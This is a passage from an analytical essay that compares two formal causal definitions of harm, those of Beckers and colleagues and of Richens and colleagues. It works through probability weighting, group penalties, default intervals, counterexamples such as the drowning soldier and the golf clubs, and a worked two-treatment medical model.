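| Two people, 1/2 each | 1 | 0.87 |
| Three people, 1/3 each | 1 | 1.05 |
| All 100 people, 1/100 each | 1 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that, for a range of Prelec's curves, the coin toss between two people has the lowest total however large the population is. They find the same pattern in some real policies. For example, some American states used lethal-injection machines with two sets of syringes and two switches, which two executioners threw at the same time. A computer chose at random which set to inject and then erased the record, so each executioner had an even chance of having killed the prisoner.

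The military draft is a less exact match. American men once knew only that the government could draft them at any time from 18 until they turned 26. A later system drafted 20-year-olds first and lowered a man's risk each year after that. The total number of draftees need not have changed, but the new system concentrated the risk on fewer men at a time.

However, the weights do not support the complaint about singling out a victim. In the table, a lottery among all 100 people is nearly twelve times as bad as choosing Bob, because the curve overweights every 1% risk. The gap grows with the population. In another of Heidari and colleagues' examples, a company can bury toxic waste beside a remote house, where it will kill the three residents, or vent it over a city of three million, giving everyone a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal disease. The expected number of deaths is three either way,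 but on the curve above, the weighted total is 3 for burying the waste and about 73,000 for venting it. A curve that treats one in a million as zero has the opposite fault and counts venting as harmless. Heidari and colleagues stress that they are interpreting people's reactions, not recommending policies.

Because Beckers and colleagues weight the probability of each context rather than each person's total risk, a person's weighted harm can depend on how a policy treats others. Suppose Bob has a 1/2 chance of suffering. If one coin decides whether he or Chloe suffers, his weighted harm is w(1/2) = 0.43. If each of them tosses a separate coin, there are four equally likely contexts and Bob suffers in two of them, so his weighted harm is 2 × w(1/4) = 0.62.

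### Billy and the five patients

Beckers and colleagues argue that with well-chosen defaults, even a plain sum of harms can avoid some of the problems of maximising expected utility. Their example is forced organ donation. Five hospital patients each need a different organ and will die without a transplant. The only organs available are those of Billy, a healthy passer-by. Maximising expected utility suggests killing Billy to save the five. But Beckers and colleagues say that if the default is that Billy and the patients "continue in their current state of health", taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

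This verdict does not follow from their definition if the patients' default is staying alive. Let utility be 1 for being alive and healthy and 0 for being dead. Billy's default utility is 1, and each patient's is d.

- If the hospital takes Billy's organs, it does him harm of min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. The patients recover, so it does them no harm.
- If the hospital leaves Billy alone, each patient dies but would have lived if it had operated. The harm to each is min(d, 1) − 0 = d, and the total is 5d.

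Killing Billy therefore does less total harm whenever d is above 0.2. The utility of a seriously ill patient's present state could easily be higher. The threshold falls as the number of patients grows, so for any positive d, some number of patients would justify killing him. Leaving Billy alone harms nobody only if d is 0, the utility of going untreated and dying. For d to be 0, "continue in their current state of health" must mean that the patients' illnesses run their course.

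One could defend this low default as in the golf clubs case, by saying that the patients are not entitled to Billy's organs, but entitlement does not always pick out a single default. Suppose the hospital also has a heart from a dead donor and carelessly lets it spoil, so the heart patient dies. Most people would say that the hospital harmed her by wasting the donor's heart, but not by sparing Billy. Either heart would have saved her, so both omissions satisfy H2. She has only one default for the whole context, and neither option gives the intuitive answer about both omissions, because a default of being alive implies that sparing Billy harmed her, while a default of being dead implies that wasting the donor's heart did not.

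Probability weighting does not help in Billy's case, because each option makes everyone's fate certain. Heidari and colleagues exclude organ harvesting from their framework because it changes the total amount of harm, not just who bears it.

### Death, headaches and small risks

The philosopher Alastair Norcross raised a different problem for adding up harm. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three events:

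- one person dies prematurely;
- five million people each have a moderate headache for a day;
- five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Many people think the death is worse, however many headaches there are. Norcross tests this view with the case of Agnes, a young woman with a fever. A passer-by can save her with a dose of antibiotics, but a billion people will be spared a headache if and only if she dies.

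The headaches, in turn, seem worse than the small risks. If five million people drive out to get headache medication, each runs about that risk, and hardly anyone thinks they should stay at home. But when the small risks come from a poisonous gas that threatens a city, they seem worse than the death. These judgments form a cycle, since the death seems worse than the headaches.

Beckers and colleagues present this as an apparent cycle, but Norcross uses it to argue against the claim that a death is worse than any number of headaches. If "better than" is transitive, the judgements about small risks imply that five million headaches are worse than one death.

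Beckers and colleagues reply that the small risks are two different cases, because people underweight the familiar risk of driving and overweight the unfamiliar risk from the gas. The order is then consistent, with the gas worst, followed by the death, the headaches and the driving.

This may well describe how people think, but much of the weighting is unnecessary. If the harm of a death is 1, five million one-in-a-million risks of death have an expected harm of 5, so the gas is worse than one death without any overweighting. Only the comparison between the headaches and the driving requires weights. Counting the risk of driving as zero has the odd result that a single headache is worse than five expected deaths on the road.

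The reply also fails to answer Norcross's argument for anyone who has thought about the risk. Someone who accepts the figure of one in a million and still thinks the drive worthwhile must put h above a millionth, if avoiding the headache is the only benefit. Five million headaches then do more harm than five deaths, and so more than one. Someone who would stay at home after thinking about the risk should withdraw the judgement that the headaches are worse, which removes the cycle.

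Weighting cannot make a death worse than *any* number of headaches either. The headaches are certain, so their probability of 1 keeps its full weight, and N of them outweigh a death once N is greater than 1/h. Norcross (1997) reached a similar conclusion in *Comparing Harms* through a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either deny that "better than" is transitive or find a misfortune that is worse than any number of slightly lesser ones. Norcross finds neither option attractive. He also points out that raising a speed limit sometimes seems reasonable, even though a few more people will die so that many can have a little more convenience.

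According to Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, most consequentialists accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a large one, and most non-consequentialists do not. Beckers and colleagues say that one person's death is intuitively worse than any number of moderate headaches. They suggest that the harm in this case falls disproportionately on a group, where the group is a single person.

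### A penalty for harming protected groups

To represent such concerns when comparing policies, Beckers and colleagues define a collective utility model. It contains a causal model, probabilities for the contexts, a utility function and default utility for each person, a list of protected groups, and two numbers, α and β.

1. Calculate the weighted expected harm to each person and add up the results.
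2. Compare the average harm in each protected group with the average in the whole population.
3. If any group's average is higher by β, add the penalty α to the total.

The modeller must list the groups in advance. They could be ethnic groups, the residents of a neighbourhood where a city wants to build a freeway, or all sets of at most five people.

In this example, a population of 100,000 includes one protected group of 10,000, β is 0.05 and α is 500. Every victim suffers one unit of harm, and probabilities have their ordinary values.

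| Victims | Average harm, everyone | Average harm, group | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, selected at random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 1,000, all from the group | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1,500 |
| 1,400, selected at random | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1,400 |

The model ranks the third policy above the second, although 400 more people suffer under it. In effect, α is the amount of extra harm one would accept to avoid treating a group unfairly. If the list includes every individual, the penalty also accounts for the objection to singling out Bob, which weighting could not do. The penalty applies if Bob is chosen, but not if a lottery is held among all 100 people, because then nobody's expected harm is above average.

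The penalty α is fixed, so a policy that already exceeds the threshold for one group incurs no further penalty for disproportionately harming a second. Beckers and colleagues note that if every available policy exceeds the threshold for some group, they all incur α, and the comparison again depends only on the sum of harms.

For any finite α, enough headaches outweigh one death. In a population of N + 1, one death gives a total harm of 1 + α. If the other N people each have a headache of harm h instead, the total is Nh, with no penalty, because no group is much worse off than average. The headaches are worse when N is greater than (1 + α)/h. If α is 1,000 and h is one ten-millionth, that takes about ten billion headaches, a limit more than high enough for practical purposes.

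Raising α as the population grows can make the model rank killing a whole town as better than killing one person. Beckers and colleagues say that α can be large enough to guarantee that a policy which harms no identifiable group is preferred to one that does. In a town of 1,000 people where each death counts as 1, this guarantee requires α to be above 999. The total for killing one resident is then more than 1,000, while the total for killing everyone is exactly 1,000, because nobody is worse off than average when everyone dies.

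The result can also depend on who is counted in the population. This happens in Billy's case when every individual is protected, β is 0.5, and the patients' default is being alive and healthy. If the population is just Billy and the five patients, killing him incurs the penalty. Sparing him does not, because the average harm is then 5/6 and each patient's harm of 1 is only slightly higher. Any α above 4 therefore protects Billy. If the population also includes the rest of a city of 100,000, whom the decision does not affect, the average harm is close to zero under either option, so both incur the penalty. The totals are then 1 + α for killing Billy and 5 + α for sparing him, so under the model, killing him is the better choice whatever the value of α.

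### An interval between harm and benefit

Policies also benefit people. Beckers and colleagues separate benefit from harm with a default interval, from d_h to d_b, within which an outcome is neutral, so benefit is not simply the reverse of harm. In the birthday example, custom calls for a present costing between $15 and $20. Suppose the child's utility is the price in dollars and the guest could have spent any amount up to $30. The table shows harm measured from the bottom of the interval and benefit measured from the top, alongside the results for a single zero point.

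| Present | Zero point at $15 | Zero point at $20 | Interval from $15 to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | harm of 3 | harm of 8 | harm of 3 |
| $18 | benefit of 3 | harm of 2 | neither |
| $26 | benefit of 11 | benefit of 6 | benefit of 6 |

An $18 present is just what custom requires, and with the interval it counts as neither a benefit nor a harm. With a single zero point, it would have to count as one or the other.

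The RBT measure has a single zero point, so benefit minus harm always equals the gain or loss in utility. With an interval, the two can differ. Replacing a $12 present with a $26 one raises the child's utility by 14. This removes 3 units of harm and adds 6 of benefit, while the other 5 units, the width of the interval, count as neither.

This hardly matters for one child, but a sum over many people can leave out a large loss. If a million children got $15 presents instead of $20 ones, they would get $5 million less in presents, yet the definition would count no harm and no loss of benefit. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that cost-benefit analysis often uses a single baseline, and their definition allows this by setting d_h equal to d_b.

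The interval can also make one death worse than any number of moderate headaches, which the group penalty could not do. If someone with a moderate headache is still at or above d_h, the headache does no harm, so any number of such headaches adds up to zero. But then a policy that gave five million people such a headache would harm nobody. And if the headaches put people even slightly below d_h, enough of them would again outweigh the death.

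## Cases on which the two definitions disagree

Beckers and colleagues published their definition in October 2022, along with two objections to the RBT measure. In November, Richens and colleagues replied in an appendix that also gives four counterexamples to the BCH definition. The journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* answers three of the counterexamples, and the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* answers the fourth.

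### The doctor who follows the guidelines

Beckers and colleagues base one objection on a case in which a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug to which she turns out to be allergic. The reaction is very rare and far worse than her illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed her, but the most obvious default action is the one the doctor took, which would make the RBT harm zero.

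Suppose the patient's utility is 0.5 if she stays ill without the drug and 0 after the reaction. The RBT harm is 0 if the default action is to follow the guideline and 0.5 if it is to give no drug. The BCH definition gives a harm of 0.5 for any default utility of at least 0.5, because it compares the reaction with what would have happened without the drug and does not require a default action.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline and need not be harmless or morally right. In this case, their baseline is giving no drug. They also point out that a risky drug can have a positive expected harm on their measure and still be the right one to give, because it saves more patients than it kills. The original objection was about doctors who do what is "morally preferable". The 2024 version refers instead to "a perfectly reasonable default action".

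The reply answers the objection, but it means that the default action makes little difference. Whether a doctor gives or omits the required treatment, Richens and colleagues take the other option as the default, which is also what the plain comparative account would use. The default makes a difference only when it is the action the agent took, as with the bystander who has no duty to help, and then the harm is zero whatever happens to the victim.

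In the journal version, Beckers and colleagues add that Richens and colleagues aim to determine whether an agent's action caused harm, but can do so only relative to a chosen default and chosen causal paths. That is true, but a BCH verdict is also relative to a utility function, a default utility and a set of variables. The more important difference is that BCH applies one default utility to everything that happens to a person in a given context, while the RBT measure allows a new default for each action. Two of the counterexamples depend on this difference.

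### Paths and contingencies

The other objection from October is that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Beckers and colleagues accept that, at least in the examples they looked at, a suitable choice of paths has the same effect as holding variables at their actual values, but they say it is unclear whether this always works.

The RBT measure can reproduce any BCH finding of harm. If X = x is a BCH harm in some context because of an alternative x′ and a contingency W, we can take x′ as the default action and block every link into a variable in W. Those variables then keep their actual values while everything else responds to x′, so the result is the better outcome o′ that H2 requires. The path-specific harm is util(o′) − util(o), which is positive. Some harms on the RBT measure are not BCH harms, however, because an outcome at or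 above the default utility is never a BCH harm.

Richens and colleagues reply that researchers in causal inference routinely study effects along particular paths, and that nobody expects the definition of such an effect to specify the paths. They also deny that they introduced paths to make up for the limits of but-for causation. That denial is hard to reconcile with their own treatment of preemption, where blocking a path changes the harm of Alice's robbery from zero to a positive number.

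They do say that to find out how harmful an action is in itself, one should exclude any effects it has through what other agents do. This rule fits their examples well, but it does not cover Batman's cannonball, which is not an agent, and it gives no basis for deciding when to consider the action in itself and when to consider its total effect.

They object that the BCH definition leaves the modeller too little choice. H2 holds if any contingency leads to a better outcome, which they compare to calculating the path-specific harm for every set of paths and reporting the largest figure.

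### The drowning soldier

A soldier is drowning in a river. His officer is on the bank and has a responsibility to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, let S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second sharpshooters fire, and let D be 1 if the soldier dies. The equations are

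- S₁ = R: the first sharpshooter fires if there is a rescue attempt;
- S₂ = ¬R: the second fires if there is none;
- D = ¬(R ∧ ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂): the soldier survives only if the officer goes in and neither sharpshooter fires.

| | R | S₁ | S₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R ← 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R ← 1, with S₁ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soldier's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies. Richens and colleagues argue that the second sharpshooter clearly harmed him, so the default utility must be above 0. With that default, H1 also holds for the officer's decision to stay on the bank. H2 holds too, because the first sharpshooter did not in fact fire, and a rescue would have succeeded with that held fixed. On the BCH definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

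On the RBT measure, with a rescue attempt as the default, the officer's total harm is zero, as the second row shows. His direct harm is also zero, because blocking both sharpshooters' responses leaves the second one firing. The harm is 1 only when the first response is blocked and the second is not, and Richens and colleagues think nobody means to ask about that case.

Their argument contains a slip. In the equations as printed, the second sharpshooter's shot is not an actual cause of the death. If he had held his fire, the soldier would have drowned, and no contingency changes that, because the officer did in fact stay on the bank. The shot would therefore not be a BCH harm with any default. Adding a variable N for death by drowning fixes this, with N = ¬R ∧ ¬S₁ ∧ ¬S₂ and D = S₁ ∨ S₂ ∨ N. The values of D stay the same, but one can now hold N at 0, which makes the shot an actual cause. The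 officer's decision is also an actual cause, by the same contingency as before, so the counterexample still holds. The RBT measure needs N too, because the total harm of the shot is zero when the soldier would have drowned anyway, and a positive figure requires blocking the path from S₂ to N.

The case is difficult for the BCH definition because it is similar to Batman's heart attack. In both, an event starts one fatal process and prevents another, and the victim would live if the event had not happened and the prevented process still did not occur. The cases differ in what triggers the prevented process. The cannonball would have killed Batman only because he was still alive, whereas the first sharpshooter reacts to the officer, whatever the second sharpshooter does. But AC2 allows the same contingency in both cases, so it yields the same verdict.

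In the journal version, Beckers and colleagues respond only to their simpler variant with the spy, and suggest appealing to the normative difference between giving an order to shoot and not giving one. That suggestion does not work for the river case. Giving no order is the more acceptable option, but the officer on the bank has a responsibility to help, so his inaction is apparently the less acceptable one. If breaches of duty are more readily counted as causes, that only strengthens the unwanted verdict. One could reply that he has no duty to attempt a rescue that is bound to fail, but judging whether it was bound to fail requires the but-for test, which the BCH definition was supposed to do without.

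### Whether strict harm reduces to the RBT measure

Richens and colleagues show how to recover the BCH definition from their own in the simplest models, which have one action, one outcome and a known context. They calculate the RBT harm with each alternative action in turn as the default action, then take the largest value. The action is a BCH harm if that value is positive and the person's utility is below the default utility.

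They claim that the same recipe also works for strict harm in more complicated models. Their reason is that H3 implies H2 and does not use contingencies. If this were right, anyone who found the verdict on the officer too harsh could switch to strict harm and would in effect be using the RBT measure with a cut-off.

H3 requires only that the alternative be no worse for the person, and Richens and colleagues copy this inequality correctly. An event that makes no difference to the person, such as the cannonball that hit Batman's corpse, therefore satisfies H3 but not H2. The claim would be correct if H3 required the alternative to be better, because switching to it would then produce a better outcome with nothing held fixed, which is enough for H2.

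If the officer had attempted the rescue, the soldier would have died anyway, so the two values compared in H3 are both 0 and the condition holds. H2 holds because of the contingency. The decision not to attempt the rescue is therefore a strict harm, although its total harm on the RBT measure is zero with either action as the default. If the inequality in H3 were changed to "less than", the officer's decision would no longer be a strict harm, but neither would Batman's heart attack.

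### Golf clubs that would have prevented a robbery

The drowning soldier example depends on a contingency. Beckers and colleagues rule out intervening on the separate parts of an outcome, so Richens and colleagues were unsure whether they meant to allow contingencies in such models. The next counterexample from Richens and colleagues doesn't need a contingency.

Eve plans to rob Bob but will not dare to if he is holding a golf club. Alice knows nothing about the plan. She considers giving Bob her golf clubs, which she has no obligation to do, and decides to keep them. Eve robs Bob.

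Suppose Alice kept her golf clubs and Eve robbed Bob. Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if she leaves him alone and he has no clubs, and 1 if she leaves him alone and he has clubs. Eve surely harmed him, so the default utility must be above 0. If Alice had given Bob the clubs, Eve would have left him alone and his utility would have been 1. All three BCH conditions therefore hold, so under the BCH definition Alice strictly harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. Richens and colleagues think she merely failed to benefit him. Their measure takes keeping the clubs as Alice's default action, so the harm is zero.

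Beckers and colleagues defend this verdict. They say the natural default in both stories is that Bob has no clubs and nobody robs him. Bob ends up at this default in Bradley's original story but below it here. They argue that causing a robbery is significantly different from causing someone to have no golf clubs, and that the definition reflects this difference without implying that anyone should blame Alice. They add that Richens and colleagues, who base the default action on Alice's obligations, have to treat the two stories alike because those obligations are the same in both.

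The quantitative definition partly supports this defence. With a default of 0.5, the harm of Alice's decision is min(0.5, 1) − 0 = 0.5. The formula counts only the robbery, not the value of the clubs. However, Eve's robbery also does harm of min(0.5, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, so Alice harmed Bob as much as Eve did. If ten neighbours also had spare clubs, any of them could have prevented the robbery by giving Bob a set, so each of them also harmed him by 0.5 unless the modeller leaves them out. Separating harm from blame makes this consistent, but hardly anyone would say the neighbours harmed Bob.

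### A separate default for each agent

In the soldier and golf club cases, a default high enough for the culprit to count as having done harm also makes someone who seems not to have done any harm count. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but Alice and Eve act in the same context. It might help to let the default vary with the agent too. With a default of 0 for Alice and 0.5 for Eve, only Eve harmed Bob. With a default of 0 for the officer and 1 for the second sharpshooter, only the sharpshooter harmed the soldier.

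These numbers need justification. The officer's default cannot always be 0, because if there were no sharpshooters and he let the soldier drown, he would have harmed the soldier. An obvious rule is to set each agent's default to the utility the affected person would have had if that agent had taken the default action. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* mentions that one could choose the default utility this way in a fixed context. The rule gives the desired defaults for Alice, Eve and the officer, whose default is 0 with the sharpshooters present and 1 without them.

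But H1 is then met exactly when the person is worse off than she would have been under the default action, which is the condition for a positive total harm on the RBT measure. H2 adds no further restriction, since switching to the default action already produces a better outcome. The BCH definition therefore reduces to the RBT measure and has the same problem with preemption. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed Batman, so his default would be 0 and the heart attack would not harm him. The second sharpshooter would not harm the soldier either, because the soldier would have drowned if the sharpshooter had not fired.

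Another option is to base each agent's default on what the victim can demand of that agent. Bob can demand that Eve not rob him, but not that Alice give him her clubs. This avoids the problem of preemption, but harm would then depend on people's duties to one another. Beckers and colleagues want a single definition that also covers harm caused by forest fires, which have no duties.

### A theft that somebody else makes good

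Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $50. His colleague Eve sees this, takes pity on him and gives him $50. Richens and colleagues use this example, with an arbitrary sum in place of the $50, to argue that one person's kindness should not cancel the harm another person did.

If Bob's default is the $1 he started with, H1 fails, so the theft does not count as harming him. Holding Eve's gift fixed and removing the theft would leave him with $51, so with a default of d, the quantitative harm is min(d, 51) − 1. To get a harm of $50, the default would have to be at least $51. This is hard to justify, since Bob never had that much money, and the required default would rise with every dollar Alice stole. The RBT measure gives a direct harm of $50 once one blocks the path from the theft to Eve's gift.

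Beckers and colleagues reply that the theft seems harmful despite the repayment only if one treats harm as a moral notion, close to blame. This reply has some merit, because Richens and colleagues do say that we may want to punish Alice in proportion to the harm. The total harm on Richens and colleagues' own measure is also zero, so they too need to ask a special question to count the theft as harmful.

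Eve's gift is harder to explain away. Without it, Bob would be $49 in debt. Under the definition of benefit in the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, an outcome must be above the default to count as a benefit. Bob's $1 only equals the default of $1, so by this definition Eve did not benefit him, which seems odd even apart from any question of praise or blame.

Beckers and colleagues could give a better answer about the theft by measuring Bob's utility earlier. In a model that stops before Eve's gift, Bob is at −$49, so the theft harmed him by $50 even if the default stays at $1. The modeller would then have to decide when to measure the outcome, which the definition does not specify.

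### Comparing each patient with the best treatment

The fourth counterexample concerns the quantitative definition, which uses the contrast that gives the largest amount of harm. The definition therefore compares each patient's outcome with the best outcome any available treatment would have given her, even if no doctor could have known which treatment that was. Suppose a drug leaves a patient exactly as ill as she would have been without it, but another drug would have cured her. If the default is being cured, the first drug harmed her under this definition.

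Richens and colleagues think doctors would normally call the first drug less effective for this patient, not harmful. Medical studies usually compare the patients who receive a drug with a control group. For example, the "number needed to harm" is how many patients must receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a given bad outcome than in a control group of the same size. Richens and colleagues accept that comparison with the best treatment may suit a doctor who can tell in advance what will work, but they object to a definition that allows no other comparison.

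Beckers and colleagues defend comparing all the options at once. They argue that if the default is not to treat, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, which conflicts with both intuition and medical practice. This is a fair criticism of using that default to judge the doctor, and Richens and colleagues would use a different one for a doctor who neglects a required treatment. The criticism is weaker against Richens and colleagues' decision rule, which weighs harm against expected utility and so can favour a treatment that harms some patients over leaving everyone untreated. The two groups also disagree about the figures for a particular pair of treatments.

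### The thief and the shooter

All these cases bear on how well a definition can identify harm from causal structure alone. The robbery and the mercy shooting that Richens and colleagues use to separate direct harm from total harm are a good test because the same equations describe both.

In this version of the robbery, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 before Eve, a more effective thief, can take both dollars. In the second story, Alice shoots Bob to keep Eve from torturing him to death.

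Let E be 1 if Eve is present and A be 1 if Alice acts. AB and EB are 1 if Alice and Eve, respectively, carry out what they intend to do to Bob. The equations are

- A = E: Alice acts if Eve is there;
- AB = A: she succeeds if she acts;
- EB = E ∧ ¬AB: Eve succeeds if she is there and Alice has not got in first.

Bob's utility Y is 2 if neither of them gets to him, 1 if Alice does and 0 if Eve does.

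| | E | A | AB | EB | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A ← 0, with EB held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In both stories the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0, so Richens and colleagues have to use direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooter.

The BCH definition gives much the same pair of answers. With a default of 2, Alice's action is a harm in both stories because of the third row, but not a strict harm because of the second row. The two sides disagree less here than they seem to, since each has one notion on which Alice harmed Bob and another on which she did not, and neither notion distinguishes the thief from the shooter.

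Richens and colleagues separate the two stories by changing the question. Beckers and colleagues could instead change the default, leaving it at 2 in the first story and lowering it to 1 in the second, on the ground that a painless death was the best Bob could hope for. H1 would then fail, and Alice's shot would not be a harm. However, the lower default also applies to what Eve did when she captured Bob. If she had not been there, Alice would not have fired and Bob would have lived, as the last row shows. Eve's presence is a strict harm with a default of 2, but it is no harm at all with a default of 1, because Bob's utility did not fall below 1.

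Beckers and colleagues keep the default where it is and object that Richens and colleagues are relying on moral intuitions about the shooter. On their view, one can say that the shot harmed Bob but was justified because the alternative was worse, as with the car that hit the fence. But the thief could say the same, since her theft also saved Bob from something worse. The difference is presumably that the shooter acted for Bob's sake and the thief for money, and neither definition includes motives. Richens and colleagues bring motives in through their choice of question, since they use total harm in the second story on the grounds that Alice fired to change what Eve would do.

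These stories also weaken one of their arguments against using Halpern's definition of causation, which is that Theorem 1 would no longer hold. The theorem states that benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility, and it also fails for direct harm. Alice's action raised Bob's utility from 0 to 1, but its direct benefit is 0 and its direct harm is 1, so benefit minus harm is −1 rather than 1.

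### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the verdicts for the stated defaults. Direct harm excludes effects that run through other agents or, in Batman's case, through the cannonball.

| Event | Default utility | BCH verdict | Default action or event | RBT total harm | RBT direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the drug that causes a reaction | Ill but untreated | Strict harm | No drug | Yes | Yes |
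| The same prescription | Ill but untreated | Strict harm | Following the guideline | No | No |
| Batman's heart attack | Alive | Strict harm | No heart attack | No | Yes |
| Officer's decision not to attempt a rescue | Alive | Strict harm | Attempting a rescue | No | No |
| Alice's keeping the clubs that would have deterred Eve | No clubs, no robbery | Strict harm | Keeping the clubs | No | No |
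| Theft of $50 that Eve repays | $1 | No harm | No theft | No | Yes |
| Prescribing an ineffective drug when another would have cured | Cured | Strict harm | No drug | No | No |
| Alice's theft of $1 before Eve can take $2 | $2 | Harm, not strict | No theft | No | Yes |
| Alice's shot that spares Bob torture | Alive and free | Harm, not strict | No shot | No | Yes |
| The same shot | Painless death | No harm | No shot | No | Yes |

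## Two treatments, computed both ways

The dispute over comparing each patient with the best treatment began with an example that Richens and colleagues use to introduce their measure. Without treatment, half the patients with a certain disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom therefore die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

Each treatment leaves 80% of patients alive, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. They cite no evidence, though Beckers and colleagues accept the claim. Both groups say doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it does less harm, but they disagree about which patients each treatment harms.

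### A thousand patients

Richens and colleagues build a causal model in which three independent traits determine whether each patient survives. Half the patients are robust, meaning they would survive without treatment. The rest are called frail here. Of all patients, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. A patient given Treatment 1 survives if she is robust or not resistant, and a patient given Treatment 2 survives if she is not allergic.

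These traits divide a population of 1,000 into the following groups. The table does not split robust patients by resistance, because resistance makes no difference to them.

| Patients | Number | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 400 | Live | Live | Live |
| Robust, allergic | 100 | Live | Live | Die |
| Frail, not resistant, not allergic | 240 | Die | Live | Live |
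| Frail, not resistant, allergic | 60 | Die | Live | Die |
| Frail, resistant, not allergic | 160 | Die | Die | Live |
| Frail, resistant, allergic | 40 | Die | Die | Die |

### The RBT figures

Let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default action be no treatment. The expected harm of a treatment is the share of patients who die on it but would have lived without it. There are no such patients on Treatment 1, so its expected harm is 0. On Treatment 2, they are the 100 robust, allergic patients, so its expected harm is 0.1.

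The expected benefit is the share of patients who live on the treatment but would have died without it. This is 0.3 for Treatment 1 (300 patients) and 0.4 for Treatment 2 (400 patients). Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in survival from 50% to 80%, as Theorem 1 requires.

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments. The harm-penalised utility, which subtracts λ times the harm, is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2. Any agent with a positive λ chooses Treatment 1.

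Richens and colleagues consider a simpler way to get the same choice, by scoring a death after Treatment 2 as worse than a death after Treatment 1. This works only while the drugs keep their present mechanisms. If the mechanisms were swapped, so that Treatment 1 cured 80% and killed 20% while Treatment 2 sometimes had no effect, the survival rates would stay the same. The score would therefore still favour Treatment 1, even though it would now be the one killing patients who would have lived.

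### Building the missing BCH model

When the default is being cured, Beckers and colleagues calculate an expected harm of 0.16 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2. Like Richens and colleagues, they assume that the effects are independent. They say the details of the causal model are unnecessary because it is enough that Treatment 2 must preempt the disease to kill a patient.

One model that fits that description has a variable T, which is 0 for no treatment, 1 for Treatment 1 and 2 for Treatment 2. The context fixes the patient's traits.

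- C = 1 if T = 1 and she is not resistant, or if T = 2 and she is not allergic: the treatment stops the disease.
- K = 1 if T = 2 and she is allergic: the treatment kills her.
- L = 1 if she is frail, C = 0 and K = 0: the disease kills her if nothing has stopped it and the treatment has not killed her first.
- D = K ∨ L: she dies if either of them kills her.

The but-for test is enough to classify most of the deaths. Of the 200 patients who die on Treatment 1, 160 would have lived on Treatment 2. Of the 200 who die on Treatment 2, 100 would have lived with no treatment, and another 60 would have lived on Treatment 1. The remaining 40 in each group are the frail patients who are both resistant and allergic, and who die whatever the doctor does.

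| A frail, resistant, allergic patient | T | C | K | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets Treatment 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T ← 0, with L held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets Treatment 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T ← 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| T ← 2, with K held at 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When she gets Treatment 2, the case works like Batman's heart attack. The disease did not kill her, and if we hold that fixed, she would have lived without the treatment. Treatment 2 is therefore an actual cause of her death. When she gets Treatment 1, no contingency saves her. Holding K at 0 prevents the allergic reaction, but the disease then kills her.

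Each death that a treatment causes counts as a harm of 1. Treatment 1 causes 160 deaths per 1,000 patients and Treatment 2 causes 200, which confirms the figures of 0.16 and 0.2.

The figure for Treatment 1 depends on an assumption in the equation for C that Treatment 2 does nothing against the disease in an allergic patient. But an allergic reaction can kill someone for whom a drug would otherwise have worked. We can represent this by setting C to 1 whenever T = 2. The same patients live and die under each treatment as before, but in the last row of the table C is now 1, so L and D are 0 and the patient lives. Treatment 1 therefore becomes an actual cause of the 40 remaining deaths, and its harm rises to 0.2, the same as Treatment 2's.

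The case now resembles the drowning soldier. No treatment would have saved these patients, but the definition compares what happened with a version of Treatment 2 that cures them without setting off their allergy. The details of the model therefore determine whether the BCH definition can explain the doctors' preference.

### Which patients make Treatment 2 worse

Even with the original equation for C, the BCH explanation depends on only 40 patients, who would have died anyway but whom Treatment 2 kills before the disease would have. They account for the whole difference of 0.04, because the but-for test gives 160 harmful deaths on each treatment and these cancel out. On the RBT measure, the difference of 0.1 comes from the 100 patients who would have recovered without treatment. The RBT explanation seems closer to what would worry a doctor about Treatment 2.

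The contrast is clearer if the traits are not independent. The table changes which patients have the allergy but keeps the number of allergic patients at 200 and all the survival rates the same. The figures in the second and third rows are new calculations, not results from either paper.

| Who is allergic to Treatment 2 | BCH: Treatment 1 | BCH: Treatment 2 | RBT: Treatment 1 | RBT: Treatment 2 |
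|---|---|---|---|---|
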